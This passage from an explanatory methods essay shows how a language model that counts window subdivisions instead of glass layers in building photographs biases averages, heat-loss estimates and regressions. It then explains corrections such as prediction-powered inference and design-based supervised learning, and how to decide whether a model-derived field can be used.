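where q is the number of layers, q′ the number of subdivisions and s the share of images for which the model switched. If windows have 2 layers on average, the model switches for 30% of them, and those have an average of 3 more subdivisions than layers, the result is 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.9. A town with ordinary double glazing now seems to have triple glazing.

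An average can look plausible even when the answers behind it are wrong. The published Swedish answers average about 1.8 when weighted by floor area, which is a plausible number of layers because the many 1s offset the 6s. The averages for separate groups are much stranger, at 1.5 for buildings with no assigned heritage value and 4.3 for nationally protected ones.

Using more images does not correct for a model that answers a different question. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that treating a model's answers as the truth can give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong quantity. With 10,000 answers that have a variance of 3, the interval is only about ±0.03, however far its centre is from the true number of layers.

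The errors also affect estimates of heat loss. Suppose an analyst uses U-values of 4.7 for one layer, 2.6 for two and 1.9 for three or more. Three buildings each have 20 square metres of double-glazed windows, and it is 20 degrees warmer inside than outside. Each building loses 2.6 × 20 × 20 = 1,040 watts through its windows, and new windows with a U-value of 1.1 would save 600 watts. If the model counts subdivisions, the estimates are as follows.

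| Subdivisions per window | Estimated heat loss | Estimated saving from new windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,880 W | 1,440 W |
| 2 | 1,040 W | 600 W |
| 6 | 760 W | 320 W |

An authority that ranked these buildings by potential savings would put the one without glazing bars first and the one with the most bars last, although all three would benefit equally. Old buildings often have glazing bars, so the error could make them look better insulated than they are.

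### The effect on regressions

If the model's answer is the outcome in a regression, substitution can reverse the sign of an estimated difference. Suppose protected buildings really have an average of 1.9 window layers and other buildings 2.1. For 60% of the protected buildings, the model counts subdivisions instead of layers, and the windows of these buildings have an average of 4 more subdivisions than layers. The model never makes this mistake for the other buildings. The protected buildings then appear to have an average of 1.9 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.3 layers, so the estimated difference between protected and other buildings is +2.2 instead of −0.2.

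Pita describes a similar case with real data, in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of 19 codes, the errors varied with who was speaking. When the models coded parents' low ambitions for their children's education, the errors differed enough between groups to reverse the sign of a relationship. A conventional classifier trained on the human codes made errors that varied with the speaker for only one of the 19 codes, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the language models' pattern of errors.

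High accuracy in the labels gives only limited protection against errors in the analysis. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 90% of the machine-made labels were correct, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues found that changing the language model or the prompt could change the size, sign and statistical significance of a coefficient. They argue that a researcher cannot assess these errors without a labelled sample to check against.

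If the model's answer is an explanatory variable, substitution usually weakens the apparent effect. Suppose heat loss depends on the number of layers, and an analyst regresses it on the model's answer instead. If the other influences on heat loss are unrelated to the answer, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by

Cov(layers, answer) / Var(answer).

Let layers have an average of 2 and a variance of 0.3, and let subdivisions have an average of 4 and a variance of 3, with no relation between the two. The model perfectly counts layers in a random three-quarters of the images and subdivisions in the rest. The covariance is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. The variance of the answers is

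0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.25 × (4 − 2)² = 1.725.

The multiplier is 0.225/1.725 ≈ 0.13, so the regression underestimates the effect by 87% even though three-quarters of the answers are exactly right. The wrong answers bias the estimate this much because they vary far more than the right ones.

### A useful predictor can be a useless measurement

Ludwig and colleagues distinguish two uses of a model's output. In a prediction problem, the researcher forecasts an outcome and can test the forecasts against outcomes the model hasn't seen. In an estimation problem, the model's answer stands in for a quantity the researcher wants to measure. A field can be a poor measure of that quantity and still predict an outcome well.

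The Stockholm heritage classifier shows how this can happen. Dabrock and colleagues used GPT's answers about each façade to predict the heritage category that experts had assigned to the building. They merged the city inventory's categories into high, medium and low. They then trained four kinds of statistical model on 80% of the buildings, using another 10% to adjust the settings and the last 10% for the final test. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best.

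| Information used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment in the proportions of the categories | about 0.35 |
| GPT's answers alone | 0.60 |
| Construction year and building type from registers | about 0.66 |
| GPT's answers and the register data | 0.71 |

GPT's answers, which included the number of panes per window, therefore added about 0.05 to the score from the registers alone. The pane number could have helped the classifier even as a count of subdivisions, and correcting it to show layers of glass might have made the classifier worse. But a score of 0.71 for heritage is not evidence that the same field can be used to estimate insulation.

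Dabrock and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can be important to the classifier when GPT consistently picks up something it associates with the requested property, but that nobody can tell exactly what that is. Architectural style was the most important feature, followed by construction year.

Prediction also needs labels, and the researchers couldn't use the classifier across Sweden because they had no comparable set of expert categories for the rest of the country. Johansson and colleagues report that it performed less well outside Stockholm. A relation between glazing bars and heritage value in one city may not hold in another. Ludwig and colleagues also require that the test cases not appear in the language model's training data. If GPT's training data included a famous building's heritage status, a correct prediction for that building would be little evidence that the model could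 predict the status of others.

### Correcting an average

A labelled sample can also correct the results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

average model answer on the unlabelled images + average of (label − model answer) on the labelled images.

Suppose the model's answers average 2.9 layers on 10,000 unlabelled images. On 200 labelled images, its answers average 3.0 layers and the true average is 2.0. The correction is the difference, 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0, and adding it to 2.9 gives an estimate of 1.9 layers. If the labelled images are a random sample of the same population and the labels are right, this estimate is unbiased even when the model answers the wrong question every time.

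It may be very imprecise, though. With n labelled and N unlabelled images, the standard error is

√[Var(model answer − label)/n + Var(model answer)/N].

Take 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled images. The true number of layers has a variance of 0.3. The model counts subdivisions, which have a variance of 3 and no relation to the layers. Variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the difference between answer and label has a variance of 3.3, and the standard error is

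√(3.3/200 + 3/10,000) ≈ 0.13.

The 200 labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.3/200) ≈ 0.04. After adding 10,000 answers, the analyst has an estimate only about as precise as one from 18 labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the model's answers an adjustable weight, λ:

average label + λ × (average model answer on unlabelled images − average model answer on labelled images).

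With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0, it uses only the labels. The best weight is

λ = Cov(label, model answer) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(model answer)].

If the answers are unrelated to the labels, the covariance is zero, so the weight is zero and the standard error returns to 0.04. In practice the analyst estimates the weight, λ, from the data, so the result can still lose a little precision when the sample is small. The weight can also be negative, for example if windows with more bars tend to have fewer layers. A count of subdivisions then contains some information about layers, and the method uses it.

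How much the answers help depends on their correlation with the labels, ρ. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the variance of the tuned estimate, relative to that from labels alone, as

1 − (1 − π)ρ²,

where π is the labelled share of all the images. For the same 200 labels and 10,000 unlabelled images, the results are as follows.

| Correlation with the true number of layers | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a model |
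|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 200 |
| 0.31 | 0.037 | 221 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 385 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 971 |

In the regression example, where three-quarters of the model's answers are perfect and the rest are counts of subdivisions, the correlation would be 0.31. The model's 10,000 answers then add only as much information as 21 extra site visits. Without tuning, including them would be worse than leaving them out, because the standard error would be 0.09. Correction keeps substitution from distorting the average, but it can't restore most of the information the analyst hoped to get from the model.

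The labelled images used for the final estimate must also play no part in developing the procedure. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns that the intervals become too narrow if analysts use the same data to train the prediction model and to draw the conclusions. A zero-shot model needs no training, but an analyst who rewrites the prompt until it does well on 200 labelled images has fitted the prompt to those images in much the same way. It is safer to use some of the labelled images to improve the prompt and keep the rest for the final estimate.

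### Correcting a regression from an uneven sample

The simple correction assumes that every image had the same chance of selection, which isn't true after sampling by scale. One could correct each scale band separately and combine the results. Egami and colleagues offer a more general method, design-based supervised learning, which works for regressions as well as averages. It allows different selection probabilities, as long as the analyst knows them and none is zero.

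The method uses the labelled items to train a separate model that predicts the right label from the language model's answer and other known variables, such as construction year. Each item's prediction comes from a version of this separate model that didn't train on that item. An unlabelled image keeps its prediction. For a labelled image with selection probability π, the method uses

prediction + (label − prediction)/π.

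Suppose a distant building had a 5% chance of being selected for a site visit, the prediction was 2.3 window layers, and the visit found 2. The adjusted value is 2.3 − 0.3/0.05 = −3.7. It is negative because the building represents 20 similar ones, so its error is multiplied by 20. Impossible values like this average out over many buildings. The adjusted values then become the outcome in the regression.

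The separate model gives this method an advantage over using the raw answers with a weight of 1. If the language model often answers 6 for double-glazed windows, the separate model can learn that an answer of 6 predicts 2 layers.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 sets of texts. In one about misinformation, 77.6% of a language model's labels were correct. Without correction, the share estimated from these labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the confidence intervals contained the true share 0.6% of the time. After correction with 100 human labels, the average bias rounded to 0.0 points, and the intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxic comments, only 56.6% of the model's labels were correct, and adding them to the human labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points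 to 4.9.

This version handles only regressions in which the model's answer is the outcome. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* covers answers used as explanatory variables. Neither method corrects the number recorded for an individual building, so an energy expert who looks up one house will still find a 6.

The requirement of a non-zero probability is also easy to break by accident. If people label the layers from the street photographs and leave out every image marked "undeterminable", those images have no chance of contributing a label. The correction then applies only to photographs that show the layers clearly, where the model probably made the fewest substitutions.

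### When the labels share the mistake

All these corrections assume that the labels are correct. If the labellers had been given the same photographs and the same question about "panes", many would also have written 6. Their labels would have agreed closely with the model's answers, and the correction would have been close to zero.

Pita argues that when a language model codes texts, agreement with human coders shows that the model is reliable, meaning it gives the same codes as other coders, but not that it measures the intended concept. In one example, ChatGPT and human raters judged from speed-dating transcripts how attracted the speakers were to each other. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

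Pita also points out that statistical correction comes after the coding and cannot reveal that the model measured the wrong concept. This doesn't contradict Egami and colleagues, whose method takes the concept from the labels, without testing them, and so can give a correct average or coefficient even if the model measured something else.

This problem is largely solvable for windows, because someone can count the layers on site. Labelling the subdivisions as well shows whether the model is counting those instead, which is the most obvious alternative. These two labels may still not be enough, since a model that infers the number of layers from a building's age could agree well with the site counts wherever layers depend closely on age. A concept such as heritage value is harder to check because a site visit can't settle it.

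The remedy is to include cases where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Pita cites an experiment by McCoy and colleagues on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers built examples where relying on shared words would give the wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell below 10%, while people scored 97%. For windows, the equivalent is old houses with new triple glazing. The analyst should report these cases separately, because deliberately chosen houses don't give the error rate for the full set.

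Pita proposes breaking a concept into smaller yes-or-no questions, requiring the model to cite evidence for each, and combining the answers by a stated rule. For a window, the model might be asked whether the photograph shows a second sheet of glass behind the first, and which reflection or spacer shows it. This would make it easier to spot when the model reached its answer in the wrong way, but Pita only outlines the method and has not yet reported a test of it. A model could also cite a reflection that isn't there.

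### Deciding what to do with a field

Before looking at the labels, the analyst should decide how much error the intended use can tolerate. A survey of insulation might need at least 90% of answers to be right in every scale band. By the calculation used for the pilot, if the answers for 29 random images from a band are all right, the analyst can rule out an error rate above 10% in that band with 95% confidence.

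| Result of the labelled sample | Decision |
|---|---|
| The answers match the intended quantity closely enough in every scale band | Use the field |
| They do so only in the sharper images | Use those answers and leave the rest blank |
| They match the substituted quantity closely enough in every band | Rename the field if that quantity is useful, otherwise treat it as a failed measurement |
| They match a mixture or neither, but people can determine the intended quantity from the photographs | Re-ask with a clearer definition, in smaller requests if necessary |
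| People cannot determine the intended quantity from the photographs | Obtain better photographs and re-ask, or discard the field |

If the analyst leaves the distant images blank, the remaining buildings may be smaller or closer to the road than the excluded ones. The analyst then can't treat the average for the remaining buildings as the average for the full set.

A field that fails as a measurement can still contribute to a corrected average if the labels show a useful correlation. It can also stay as an input to a classifier that does well on separate test cases. In that case, it should have a name such as "model's answer about panes" so that nobody later mistakes it for the number of layers.

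After re-asking, the analyst needs to check the answers against labels that were not used to write the new prompt. If the answers still fail but people can read the right number from the same pictures, another model may be worth trying. If people can't read it either, the analyst should drop the field, and the site visits already made provide the best available estimate.
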